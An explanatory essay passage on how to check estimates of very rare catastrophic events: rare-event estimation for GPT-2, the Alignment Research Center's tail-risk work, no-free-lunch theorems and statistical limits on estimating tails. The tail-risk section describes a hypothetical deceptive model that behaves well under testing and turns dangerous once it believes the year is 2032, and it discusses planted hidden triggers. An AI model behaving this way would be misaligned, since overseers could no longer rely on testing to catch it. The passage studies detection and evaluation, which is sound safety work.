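Checking estimates of much smaller probabilities requires a better way to find the true value. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, September 2026) does this by choosing events with a convenient structure. One is the appearance of the word "Sorceress" in the 50 tokens that the small model GPT-2 writes after "Once upon a time", which happens about 6 times in 100,000. At every step, the model assigns an explicit probability to each possible next token. The researchers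 let it write ordinary stories and, for each one, added up the target token's probability at every step until the token first appeared or the story ended. The average of these sums converges on the true probability, and every story contributes to it even if the word never appears.

This shortcut let them measure probabilities near 1 in a billion with a standard error of about 1 per cent. Counting appearances would have taken about 100 billion stories to get within 10 per cent. The final estimates under test came from importance sampling without the shortcut. This method counted only whether the event had occurred and applied the usual correction.

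Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on two models. For single-word events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used to train the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate, 95 per cent of the estimates for GPT-2 typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true value. Whether that passes depends on how much error the test allows. Estimates this accurate can distinguish a risk of 1 in a billion from 1 in a million, but a regulator who needs to know whether a risk is 1 or 5 in a billion would need better ones.

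The most useful result on extrapolation concerns a rival method by Dorman and colleagues. It estimated moderately frequent events accurately, but for events rarer than about 1 in 100,000 it produced no instances of the event, even with 1.38 times the computation. A tester who had checked it only on the more common events could not have discovered this.

Tests with known answers can also expose errors that an estimator's own diagnostics miss. Importance sampling is right on average for any event, however rare, provided the altered model can produce every version of the event. But the altered model may produce some versions so rarely that they almost never appear in the samples. If the missing versions account for 99 per cent of the true probability, nearly every estimate will be a hundred times too low, and the estimates may still agree closely with each other. Yang and colleagues acknowledge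 that an estimator's samples cannot certify that no versions are missing from them.

The choice of score also matters. A common score, the squared relative error, is 81 for an estimate ten times too high but only 0.81 for one ten times too low. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, the event with the worst estimates, which were systematically too low, appeared to show the largest improvement over plain sampling. They therefore measured how many factors of ten separated each estimate from the truth. This is a sensible choice for catastrophe risk, because underestimates create false reassurance.

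These tests were easier than real applications in one respect, because the researchers could directly raise the probability of the target word while training the altered model. Real failures rarely provide such a clear signal. The method's advantage over plain sampling shrank for harder events. When three particular words had to appear in any order, the largest gain was about 11-fold, counting the compute used for training, and plain sampling took less compute for the most common combinations. Yang and colleagues say the method remains difficult to evaluate on complex real-world failures because nobody has verifiable probabilities for them.

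In another paper from September, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts. They defined a random source of prompts and estimated how often these would make a model write an extremely long answer or repeat itself endlessly. At each stage, their method finds the most extreme tenth of the answers, then searches among similar prompts for more extreme ones. It multiplies the shares from each stage, so three stages of one in ten give 1 in 1,000.

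Eshra and colleagues also checked four of their set-ups by direct sampling, and in each the average of five runs fell within the resulting 95 per cent interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that those comparisons covered, and they warn against reading their estimates as rates in everyday use. Changing the source of prompts sometimes changed the estimate by a factor of up to a hundred.

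All three papers therefore provide real evidence about the models they tested, which answers part of the sceptical case. But the evidence covers only what the model does. Whether a harmful answer leads to a disaster also depends on the people who receive it and the defences they meet, which nobody can test by rerunning them 10,000 times.

### Probabilities beyond the reach of sampling

Some researchers want to estimate the risk of failures so rare that no tester will ever see one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that developers usually look for catastrophic behaviour by searching for inputs that trigger it. If those inputs are rare enough, the search finds none, and a model that is rarely dangerous looks the same as a safe one. A deceptive model would make the problem worse by behaving well when it suspects a test.

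In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Center's work, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers can try to convince it that 2032 has arrived by giving it newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model may notice inconsistencies. Its dangerous behaviour might then be extremely rare in testing and common once 2032 arrives.

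The Center hopes to estimate such probabilities from the model's internal structure, without finding a triggering input. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal conditions at once, and each holds for 1 input in 100. If the conditions are independent, the probability is 1 in 10⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. This estimate depends heavily on independence, because if the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 1 in 100.

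Very rough estimates might be good enough for this purpose. The Center expects a deceptive model to act catastrophically far more often than a harmless one, because it sometimes does so deliberately. An estimator could then be useful even if it were off by several orders of magnitude, and a tester could set the passing threshold accordingly.

Tests on probabilities large enough to measure can imitate the real problem if the tester has much more computing than the estimator. Hilton describes experiments on small language models in which each estimator could use about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model. The events had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, so plain sampling would usually find none. The researchers measured the true probabilities with a billion runs. The Center's structural method beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better still. The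 Center has since turned to simpler networks with random weights, where it has one method that outperforms plain sampling. Hilton conjectures that reasoning from a network's structure can match sampling on any quantity, given the right hints about that structure, but says nobody has demonstrated this for realistic trained models.

Such checks can quickly refute a structural method. The Center describes a tiny network that calculates the same complicated yes-or-no function twice and outputs whether the two answers agree. They always do, so the true probability of agreement is 1. A method that models one layer at a time, without tracking how earlier layers produced their results, gives 0.5. A few runs of the network are enough to expose the error, and the same kind of error could badly distort an estimate for a rare event. The Center considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed,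 partly for this reason.

Passes at testable probabilities are harder to extrapolate to smaller ones. If an estimator's error stays about the same from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, that is some reason to expect a similar error at 1 in 10 billion, but a much weaker reason to expect one at 1 in 10⁴⁰. Dorman and colleagues' method failed below 1 in 100,000, which shows how suddenly performance can change. The case for extrapolating is stronger if someone can explain why the error should not grow and can test that explanation separately, for instance by checking whether the 20 conditions are independent.

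A tester can also build a rare event into a network, so that its probability is known even when it is too small to measure by sampling. A planted trigger that fires only when 40 random yes-or-no inputs all match a secret pattern has a probability of about 1 in 1.1 trillion, and the tester knows this without running the network. But a planted trigger may be easier or harder to detect than one that arises in training. Hilton notes that, without a hint, it may be infeasible to tell whether a network contains a hidden trigger, so even a good estimator might fail such a test.

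Even an exact probability applies only to the inputs the testers specified. The Center concedes that a deceptive model might have information about a future situation that the testers can't anticipate or reproduce. An estimate based on their inputs would then miss the danger.

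## What no-free-lunch theorems imply for passes and for failures

Anyone who cites passes in many different worlds as evidence of an estimator's general skill is inferring its performance on a new problem from its past performance. The no-free-lunch theorems from machine learning concern that inference. Wolpert published the best-known version in 1996. They state that an algorithm that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. Sceptics use the theorems to argue that passes are worthless, but the theorems also apply to failures.

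### The theorem and a proof by counting

A supervised learning algorithm receives examples with their correct answers and then predicts the answers for new inputs. Suppose the answers are yes or no, and every possible way of assigning answers to inputs gets equal weight. Wolpert's theorem shows that every algorithm then has an expected error of one half on inputs outside the examples, the same as a coin toss.

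*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a finite version with a short proof. Suppose there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible answers, so that a function is a list of *n* answers. The learner has seen the correct answers for *m* of the inputs. Those answers fix *m* entries in the list and leave *n* − *m* free, so *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations. Choosing an answer for any one unseen input fixes one more entry, which leaves *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ functions. This number is the same for every answer, so whatever the algorithm predicts for that input, exactly one in *k* of the functions that fit the observations agrees with it.

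Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways of labelling them tasty or not tasty. Someone has tried six kinds and disliked them all. Four labellings are left, because each of the two untried kinds may be tasty or not. A learner who predicts that neither is tasty will be right about both in one of the four cases, right about one in two cases, and wrong about both in the last, so the average error is one half. A learner who predicts that both are tasty, despite the six disliked bowls, has the same average error.

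In the no-free-lunch argument about risk estimators, each world is one input, and the correct answer is the size of its true risk, in ten bands from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 10 billion. Suppose a tester builds 1,000 worlds and the estimator names the right band for every one. The real world is input number 1,001. Ten functions fit the 1,000 known answers, one for each band that might contain the real risk, and only one of them matches the estimator's answer for the real world. If all ten get equal weight, the estimator has a 10 per cent chance of being right, the same as a random guess.

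Running more tests doesn't help unless one of the test worlds is identical to the real one. If describing a world takes 40 yes-or-no features, there are about 1.1 trillion kinds of world, and a million tests cover fewer than one in a million of them.

The same argument applies to an estimator's record on real problems, because we can repeat the count with whole problems as the inputs. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each choose a method for every problem. Smith's choices have won most of the time. If all possibilities get equal weight, Smith still has no better than an even chance of winning the next contest, even if Jones always searches at random. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evolution. In their toy model, each creature is born with a fixed rule for answering questions, and only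 those that answer correctly survive the day. If the first generation contains every possible rule equally often, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

The claim that all algorithms perform equally well also depends on how errors are scored. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it need not hold when answers are scored as anything other than right or wrong. For catastrophe risk, it makes more sense to count how many factors of ten separate the estimate from the truth. With equal weight on the ten bands, an estimator that always picks the fifth is off by 2.5 bands on average, while one that always picks the first is off by 4.5. So some estimators beat others under equal weights, but only by guessing closer to the middle, and the tests still contribute nothing.

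### Equal weight on every possible world

Nobody disputes the count, but turning it into a probability requires the premise that all possible worlds deserve equal weight, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on that premise. Giving every list of answers equal weight is the same as assuming that each answer is set by a separate roll of a fair die, which makes the answers already seen irrelevant to the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that this amounts to assuming a universe in which learning is impossible.

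The premise of equal weighting also implies more than most sceptics would accept. It makes a thousand years of flood records as worthless as a thousand test worlds, so anyone who would rather rely on the records than on a guess has already rejected it. It is also hard to state without choosing arbitrarily how to divide the possibilities. With ten bands, the estimator's chance of being right about the real world was 10 per cent. With only two possibilities, that its error is within the limit or outside it, the chance becomes 50 per cent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that philosophers and statisticians have long given up equal weighting as an objective default.

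Wolpert describes equal weights as a tool for proving things about other weightings, not as something to believe, and stresses a formula that holds for all weightings. An algorithm's overall performance is the sum, over all possible problems, of its performance on each problem multiplied by the probability that the world presents that problem. An algorithm therefore does well to the extent that it performs well on the problems that actually occur. In principle, simulation can supply all the performance figures, because the tester can build any world and run the estimator in it, but it can't supply the probabilities of those worlds.

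Wolpert argues that an algorithm can't be defended just by pointing out that real-world problems obviously aren't all equally probable, because the unequal probabilities might favour a rival algorithm. He also proves that every algorithm ties again when the average runs over all possible probability distributions on problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this again assumes equal weights without a reason, now for distributions instead of problems.

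In his earlier work, Wolpert put the burden of proof on the user of an algorithm to show that the world suits it, whereas Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it on Wolpert to justify equal weights. Each side seems right about a different claim. A sceptic who says that passes are worthless needs an argument for equal weights, and nobody has a good one. But the lack of such an argument doesn't show that the real world suits a particular estimator, so a developer who wants to certify one still needs an argument that it does.

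### Justification relative to a model

If all algorithms really were equally good, there would be no reason to choose the estimator with the best test results. Wolpert accepts this. Cross-validation, the standard practice, means holding back some data and choosing the method that predicts them best, while "anti-cross-validation" means choosing the one that predicts them worst. When all possible problems are weighted equally, the two do equally well on new cases. Wolpert admits that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation. He concludes that scientists must be making some assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

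Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puzzle comes from treating a learning algorithm as if it took in only data. Many standard algorithms also need a model, a set of candidate answers that the user supplies. The model contains the user's assumptions about the world, and the algorithm can then be judged by how well it uses the model. For example, suppose the model is a list of *F* prediction rules, and the algorithm picks the rule with the fewest errors on *n* examples. If the examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same source, whatever that source is, the chosen rule's expected error exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most √(ln *F*/(2*n*)). An algorithm that picks the rule with the most errors provably ends up close to the worst on the list.

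The result is a good answer to the claim that nothing distinguishes one method from another, but it is much less useful for catastrophe estimates. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, the chosen rule's error rate is within 1.9 percentage points of the best. But if a flood tops the wall in one year out of 10,000, a rule that never predicts a flood is wrong only 0.01 per cent of the time, well within that margin. To bring the guaranteed margin down to 1 in 100,000, the formula requires about 35 billion examples. Sharper bounds for rules that are almost always right still require something like a million. A tester can simulate that many years, but no river has a record that long, and the guarantee would apply to the river only if the simulated years and the real ones came from the same source.

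Bayesian estimators can be defended similarly, but the defence has a similar gap. If the model contains the true process, the posterior concentrates around the truth as data accumulate, under weak conditions and with a suitable prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald warn that if the model does not contain the true process, the posterior may never concentrate around even the best approximation in the model, however much data accumulate.

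A justification relative to a model supports the tested-worlds claim, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald say it leaves open whether the model suits the real world. They draw on philosophers who argue that Hume was wrong to look for a single assumption behind all inductive reasoning. A hydrologist only has to show that the tail of this river's flood distribution has a certain shape, not that nature in general is uniform. But that assumption about the tail needs support from earlier evidence, which rests on assumptions of its own. The chain soon reaches well-tested physics and measurements from other rivers, but the evidence may run out after a step or two for a catastrophe whose mechanism nobody has seen.

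### The compressibility of real data

Another reply is that real data are nothing like the data that are typical when all possible datasets are weighted equally. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, measure the difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given dataset. Almost all possible datasets have no pattern to exploit. If a fair coin determines every bit, the chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than the dataset can produce it is below 1 in 500,000. They prove that on data without such patterns, no model of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing once the dataset is large.

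Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the labels in tables of data and in two standard image collections, then used the networks to compress the labels. In most cases the compressed labels and the network together took up much less space than the labels alone, which would be extremely unlikely if all labellings were equally probable. They also turned tables on subjects such as airline delays into images, and networks designed for images still learned to predict the labels. Even untrained language models with random settings tended to produce simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real-world problems share a lot of structure, that neural networks favour the same kind of structure, and that the no-free-lunch theorems are therefore not directly relevant to building models.

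This is strong evidence against equal weights for ordinary data. It is harder to apply to the tail, because compression measures how well a model accounts for the data as a whole. Suppose the yearly chance of a flood over the wall is 1 in 1,000 and a model puts it at 1 in 10,000. That error lengthens the compressed record by an average of about 0.002 bits a year, or 0.2 bits a century. A model can therefore compress the record almost perfectly and still underestimate the chance of a flood by a factor of ten. A research brief from the Santa Fe Institute describes a similar trade-off behind the theorems, in which an algorithm can do slightly better than a rival on most problems but must then do much worse on the others.

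A preference for simple worlds doesn't determine the shape of the tail either. The exponential flood world and the heavier-tailed one both have formulas that fit on half a line, yet their risks for the 9.21-metre wall differ by a factor of about 25. Which formula counts as simpler depends on the language they are written in. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that choosing the language is part of the assumption about the world, and that calling the result Occam's razor makes a special assumption look like a general principle of method. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which deals with predictions about a technology that doesn't exist yet, finds it unclear how the razor is relevant to decisions.

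Ebtekar and colleagues make the more basic objection that Goldblum and colleagues argue from a record of solved problems when they infer from past datasets that future ones will be simple too. Under equal weights, such a record is worthless. The evidence from past datasets will persuade anyone who already accepts learning from experience, including most sceptics about test worlds, but it can't refute a belief in equal weights.

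### Universal induction

Ebtekar and colleagues accept the counting argument and conclude that every useful method must start with a bias that didn't come from data. They recommend a bias towards short programs. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, averages the predictions of all possible computer programs, giving shorter ones more weight. Scientist AI's prior weights theories similarly.

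The method comes with a guarantee that holds for any data. If a program has weight *w*, the average includes *w* times the probability that the program gives to the data, so the average is at least that large. With a weight of 1/1,024, it can be at most 1,024 times worse than the program. Over a million daily weather forecasts, that penalty is negligible, because it comes to less than a thousandth of a per cent per forecast.

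For catastrophe risk, the entire penalty can fall on a single event. In the earlier example about Scientist AI, the true theory B started with about 1/1,024 of the weight, and the data increased that weight by a factor of ten. The posterior still understated the chance of harm by the remaining factor of about 100, even though the guarantee held throughout.

A weight can also be far smaller than 1/1,024 if the program relies on specialised background knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give the method access to everything the forecaster has, such as software, datasets and a copy of the web. They prove that a rival can then do much better only if its code contains extra information about the data. Since nobody can create such information from nothing, no method people could realistically use will do much better overall. This is a serious argument for the method as an ideal, and a better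 answer to equal weighting than an appeal to past success. But certifying an estimate means showing that it is close to the truth, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that even their ideal may not predict accurately.

No computer can run the ideal exactly, so a real estimator can only approximate it. Researchers also disagree about how well defined the ideal is. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the weights depend on the programming language, and that two versions of the method can give probabilities for the same sequence of data that differ by any factor. Ebtekar and colleagues hope to avoid this by letting the method use every language the forecaster has, which makes the original choice matter less. The remaining differences may be tolerable when data are plentiful, but they are harder to dismiss for an event that has never happened, because the starting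 weights may largely determine the answer.

Ebtekar and colleagues note that the no-free-lunch theorems still apply even if test worlds are drawn from random programs, which would cover every simple world in proportion to its weight. Researchers have trained neural networks on data like this, and the networks did well on new inputs. But a perfect fit to the training inputs is compatible with any behaviour elsewhere, so their success must come partly from a bias they had before training.

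The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has proposed another way around the theorems, called meta-induction, which means following the methods that have predicted best so far. Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that any advantage of meta-induction comes from correlations between the errors of different methods, and that Schurz favours a particular prior. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, denies that meta-induction is tied to any prior. This dispute matters little for catastrophe estimates, because learning which method predicts best requires observing outcomes, and catastrophes are too rare for that.

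### Whether a failure refutes

When all functions get equal weight, failures are as uninformative as passes. Suppose the estimator had named the wrong band in all 1,000 test worlds. Ten functions would still fit the known answers, and one of them would agree with the estimator about the real world. The estimator's chance of being right there would be 10 per cent, the same as after 1,000 passes. So under equal weights, the no-free-lunch theorems can't be combined with Popper's view that tests can refute but never confirm, though sceptics often combine them.

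Some no-free-lunch results need no weights, and they raise a different problem for treating failures as refutations. Sterkenburg gives a simple proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that every method a computer can run fails in some world a computer can also run. At each step, the world's program runs the method, then produces an outcome that the method gave a probability of one half or less. The method never learns to predict this world, even though the world follows a fixed rule.

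*Absolutely no free lunches!* (Belot, 2020) proves that such failures are the norm. In the simplest version, a method guesses each next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on. The digits before that point determine the whole sequence, because every later digit matches the method's guess. A method can therefore succeed on at most one sequence for each possible finite opening, and these openings can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. There are too many endless sequences to number this way, so every method fails on a larger infinity of sequences than it succeeds on.

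So a tester knows in advance that any estimator will fail in some world, and finding one is unsurprising. A test world can legitimately run the estimator's own code in order to contradict it, but no engineer would reject an estimator for failing there, because no river works like that. A failure does refute the claim that the estimator is accurate throughout a class that includes that world, without any assumption about weights. It counts against using the estimator in reality only if the test world resembles the real one in whatever caused the failure.

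This is a version of the Duhem problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. A prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with other assumptions, such as how the instruments work, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is wrong, but not which. Here the hypothesis is that the estimator is accurate for the real river, and the extra assumption is that the test world resembles the river. If the estimator fails the test, its developer can still claim that it is accurate for the real river and that the test world doesn't resemble the river.

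A small calculation shows how much depends on the resemblance between the test world and the real one. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an estimator is accurate for a real river, and someone tests it in one simulated world. With some probability the result carries over, meaning that the estimator passes if it is accurate for the river and fails if it isn't. Otherwise it is equally likely to pass or fail, whether or not it is accurate for the river. In the last row of the table, the assumption is instead that the river is at least as hard a case as the test world. Every estimator that is accurate for the river would then pass, along with, say, 60 per cent of the inaccurate ones.

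| Assumed link between the test world and the river | Chance that the estimator is accurate for the river, after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None, as under equal weights | 50% | 50% |
| 10% chance that the result carries over | 55% | 45% |
| 90% chance that the result carries over | 95% | 5% |
| The river is at least as hard as the test world | 63% | 0% |

In the first three rows, a failure lowers the figure exactly as much as a pass raises it, because passes and failures are equally likely there when the result doesn't carry over. In an unusually hard test world, a pass is more informative than a failure. Suppose 90 per cent of estimators fail in the test world for reasons unrelated to the river, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the result carries over. A pass then raises the figure from 50 to 92 per cent, while a failure lowers it only to 32 per cent.

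Only the last row fits the slogan that tests can refute but not validate. It matches the defenders' argument that an estimator is unlikely to do better with patchy real-world data and messy real mechanisms than in a clean simulation. That argument is often reasonable, and it is strongest for coding errors, because the same faulty program would run on the river's data. It is wrong for the exponential flood formula on a river whose levels really are exponential.

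Past data may not reveal which case applies. Wolpert notes that two universes can produce exactly the same observations so far and differ afterwards, so scientists could not tell from those observations which one they live in. The two flood worlds are a milder case, since a century of water levels does little to tell them apart. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) points out that a procedure for deciding which test worlds are realistic doesn't remove the problem, because the choice of procedure needs its own justification. In practice the regress ends when people agree on some background knowledge, and the amount available varies enormously between catastrophes.

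### Which sceptical premises fit together

A sceptic who gives all possible worlds equal weight can consistently hold that passes are worthless as evidence, but must then accept that failures and historical records are worthless too. Such a sceptic has no grounds for preferring an estimator that passed every test to one that failed every test. Few people who call for caution about catastrophe estimates would want that conclusion, since it leaves them no evidence to support their caution.

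The conclusion is much the same if we drop equal weights and say only that nobody knows how test worlds relate to reality. If the mechanism of a catastrophe is so obscure that nobody can say whether a test world resembles it, a developer can dismiss a failed test as easily as a sceptic can dismiss a passed one. Failures of calculation are the main exception, because they don't depend on the mechanism.

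Anyone who gives failures heavy weight and passes almost none must assume that reality is at least as hard for an estimator as the test world. That assumption needs evidence about reality. A hydrologist can supply some for a river, but someone who maintains that the mechanism is completely unknown can't make the assumption without contradiction. A weaker version may still be defensible, because real data are usually scarcer and noisier than simulated data, whatever the mechanism. An estimator that needs clean, plentiful data even to pass in simulation will therefore probably do badly on real data.

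The most defensible sceptical position is the earlier one, which does not rely on the no-free-lunch theorems. It denies only that passing makes the real process any more likely to belong to the tested class. That is consistent with learning from experience, but it applies to failures as well as passes. If someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the real process resembles the tested worlds, that figure limits how much a pass in those worlds can count for the estimator and how much a failure can count against it.

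## What data can and cannot show about a tail

That 30 per cent has to rest on evidence about the real process, most obviously the record of that process. But without further assumptions, a record provides little information about events rarer than any it contains. Statisticians have proved several theorems to this effect, and the proofs help identify which assumptions would let an estimator do better.

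### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a certain catastrophe has a 1 in a million chance of happening each year in some world A. World B is identical except for one extra hazard, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing the same catastrophe, independently of everything else. The yearly risk in B is therefore about 101 in a million.

An estimator receives a 1,000-year record. The chance that the extra hazard never struck in that time is 0.9999 to the power 1,000, or about 0.905. If it never struck, B's record is identical to the one A would have produced. Because the estimator uses only the record, it gives the same answer in both worlds.

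An answer within a factor of ten of the truth can be at most 10 in a million in A and must be at least 10.1 in a million in B, so no answer is that close in both. If an estimator comes within a factor of ten on 95 per cent of the records from A, it must miss on at least 86 per cent of the records from B, because 0.95 × 0.905 is 0.86. An estimator can hedge by sometimes answering for B after a quiet record, but it then fails less often in B and more often in A. If it fails at the same rate *f* in both worlds, *f* must be at least 0.905 × (1 − *f*), which means at least 47.5 per cent.

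This argument doesn't depend on how the estimator works, so it applies equally to a formula, a panel of experts and an AI model with unlimited computing power. With a longer record of nearly 30,000 years, an estimator could get the failure rate in both worlds down to 5 per cent. But a hazard of 1 in 300,000 would then be as hard to detect as the hazard of 1 in 10,000 was with the shorter record.

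The record without a catastrophe still puts an upper limit on the risk. If the years are independent and the risk is constant, 1,000 years without the catastrophe rule out a yearly risk above 3 in 1,000 at the 95 per cent level. That limit is valid in both A and B, though it is nearly 30 times the true risk in B. A Bayesian could report a single figure for the risk, but it would depend almost entirely on the prior, as in the Scientist AI example.

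Statisticians call this kind of proof Le Cam's two-point method. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, applies it to AI systems that behave differently under some condition that is rare in testing and common in use. One of the paper's examples is a driverless car that rarely encounters snow in tests and then goes to an owner in a snowy region. Suppose that it snows on 1 in 10,000 test drives and on every drive the owner takes, and that the car either handles snow perfectly or fails on 20 per cent of snowy drives. After 1,000 random test drives, Srivastava's bound implies that any estimate of the owner's risk has an expected error of at least 4.5 percentage points for one of the two cars. Because the bound concerns the worst case, it shows that a car with clean test results could still fail its owner often, but not how many cars are dangerous.

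### Average losses, densities and record-breaking years

Estimation is even harder when it must include the size of the harm, as when an insurer calculates an average yearly loss. Suppose a record shows no losses in 1,000 years. A hidden hazard with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year adds $1 million to the average yearly loss if it would cost $10 billion, and $1 billion if it would cost $10 trillion. The record is the same in both cases. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) contains a short proof along these lines. Whatever interval a method gives for a record of zeros, a large enough unseen loss would put the true average outside it.

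The general result dates from Bahadur and Savage (1956), *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. They assumed that the observations are independent draws from one unknown distribution, which belongs to a broad class of candidates. Every candidate has a finite mean, any number is the mean of some candidate, and any mixture of two candidates is also a candidate. They proved that a test's chance of rejecting a false value for the mean can never exceed the chance it is allowed of rejecting a true one. Likewise, if a method's intervals contain the true mean at least 95 per cent of the time for every candidate, they also contain any other given number at least 95 per cent of the time.

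*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) shows that nobody can calculate from the sample an upper limit on an estimator's expected error that holds, with even a small fixed probability, for every candidate distribution, so error bars on an estimate of the mean are worthless for a class this broad.

The mixtures cause the problem because they allow someone to add a tiny chance of an enormous loss to any distribution. A cap on the possible loss prevents this, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) concludes that intervals for a mean need such a cap to be valid for all distributions. For example, if no loss can exceed $10 billion, 1,000 years without a loss put the average below $30 million a year at the 95 per cent level. A probability is an average of zeros and ones, so it already has a cap, which is why the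 data could give a limit of 3 in 1,000 for worlds A and B. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) mentions other assumptions that statisticians use, such as a known variance or a condition on the tail.

Assuming that a distribution is smooth, as those of natural quantities usually are, is not enough to guarantee a good estimate of its tail. In *On the impossibility of estimating densities in the extreme tail*, Beirlant and Devroye (1999) studied estimates of the density of a sample's highest value, which is the curve that describes how likely each possible maximum is. They assumed only that the sample consists of independent draws from a distribution with a density. They proved that for every estimator there is a density with a single peak and no kinks of any kind for which the estimates do not converge on the truth as the sample grows. An estimator might still converge for some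 narrower class of densities, but the restriction has to concern the tail itself.

A simpler quantity is the chance that next year breaks the record. After 1,000 years of data from any continuous distribution, this chance is 1 in 1,001 on average, because each of the 1,001 years is equally likely to be the highest. For a particular set of data it may be quite different, and in 90 per cent of cases it lies between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 330. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that for every estimator of this chance there is a distribution on which its percentage error does not shrink towards zero, however many years of data there are.

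Their proof also uses two worlds. It moves probability between neighbouring values far out in the tail, so that the two distributions sometimes yield identical samples even though their remaining tail probabilities differ by a ratio of 7 to 5. In the version for discrete data, the guaranteed error is only one part in 10,000, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, although Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the best figures. So the theorem rules out a universal guarantee of ever-increasing accuracy, but it doesn't show that estimates just beyond the record are bad in practice. Far beyond the record, the simple argument about A and B gives much larger errors.

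Mossel and Ohannessian also describe cases in which learning is possible. If the distribution belongs to a simple family with one unknown parameter, the bulk of the data determines that parameter and therefore the tail. Some heavy-tailed distributions can be learned without assuming a formula. For example, the share of a large text made up of words that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next word will be new. This method works because there are always plenty of such words, and it fails when the tail is so light that they run out.

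### Judging an algorithm from outside

A developer might reply that the aim is to certify the procedure, even if any one estimate is hard to certify. Luo and Barber (2024) distinguish two questions that people often confuse in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*. The first is how well a particular fitted model performs, such as the flood formula with its settings chosen for one river. The second is how well the algorithm performs on average over all the datasets of a given size that the same source might have produced.

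In a black-box test, the tester may run the algorithm but may not analyse its code. Such a test is valid if, for every algorithm and every source of data, it certifies a bad algorithm at most, say, 5 per cent of the time. If there are infinitely many possible inputs or answers, so that the tester cannot try them all, and a single error can be arbitrarily large, then a valid test certifies even a perfect algorithm at most 5 per cent of the time.

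If errors have an upper limit, whether a test can certify an algorithm depends on the amount of data. Suppose the algorithm trains on *n* observations, the tester has *N*, and the aim is to certify an error rate below 10 per cent. For an algorithm that never errs, the chance of certification is at most about 5 per cent × (1/0.9)^(*N*/*n*). This bound is under 6 per cent when *N* equals *n*, 14 per cent when *N* is ten times *n*, and 100 per cent only when *N* is about 28 times *n*. For certifying an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the bound reaches 100 per cent when *N* is about 30,000 times *n*. Reusing the data does not raise these bounds. Luo and Barber show that a crude test, which splits the data into separate batches and tries the algorithm once on each, is close to the best possible.

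Their definition of a black-box test allows the tester to run the algorithm on simulated data as often as they like. But if the tester assumes nothing about the algorithm or the real source of data, the ceiling on what the test can certify about performance on that source still depends on *N*, the number of real observations, and no amount of simulation can raise it. Of these theorems, this one is the most relevant to the dispute about test worlds. The problem disappears within a test world, where the tester can generate 30,000 fresh datasets in an afternoon.

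There are several ways to avoid the theorem's limit. A tester who can read the code may be able to work out the error rate mathematically. A fitted model is easy to check if some data were held back from training, although 1,000 held-back cases without an error only put its error rate below 3 in 1,000. Luo and Barber also considered stable algorithms, whose predictions change only slightly when one observation is removed. They found that assuming stability helps only when every dataset leads to nearly the same performance, and testing the algorithm is then essentially the same as testing the fitted model.

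Even a fitted model can be hard to judge if it gives a separate probability for each situation, as Scientist AI's Predictor would for each proposed action. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) concludes that when situations never repeat exactly, intervals that are valid for every source of data cannot shrink to zero width, however much data there is. For example, every action might have a 30 per cent chance of causing harm, or 30 per cent of actions might be certain to cause harm and the rest certain not to, with no pattern to which ones are harmful. If no action occurs twice, the data look the same in both cases. Averages over large groups of actions are still easy to estimate.

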